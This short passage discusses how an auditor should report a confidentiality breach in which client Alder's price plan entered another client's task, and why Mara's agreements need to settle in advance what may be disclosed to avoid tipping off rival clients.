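A breach is harder to report. The auditor has to tell Alder that its price plan entered another client's task, and Alder will ask whose. The answer matters because Cedar could do little with the plan and Birch could do a lot, but giving it would expose one of Mara's other clients. Her agreements should settle in advance what the auditor may disclose. If she waits until after a breach to ask Birch for permission, Birch will learn from the request that it may have received a rival's secret.
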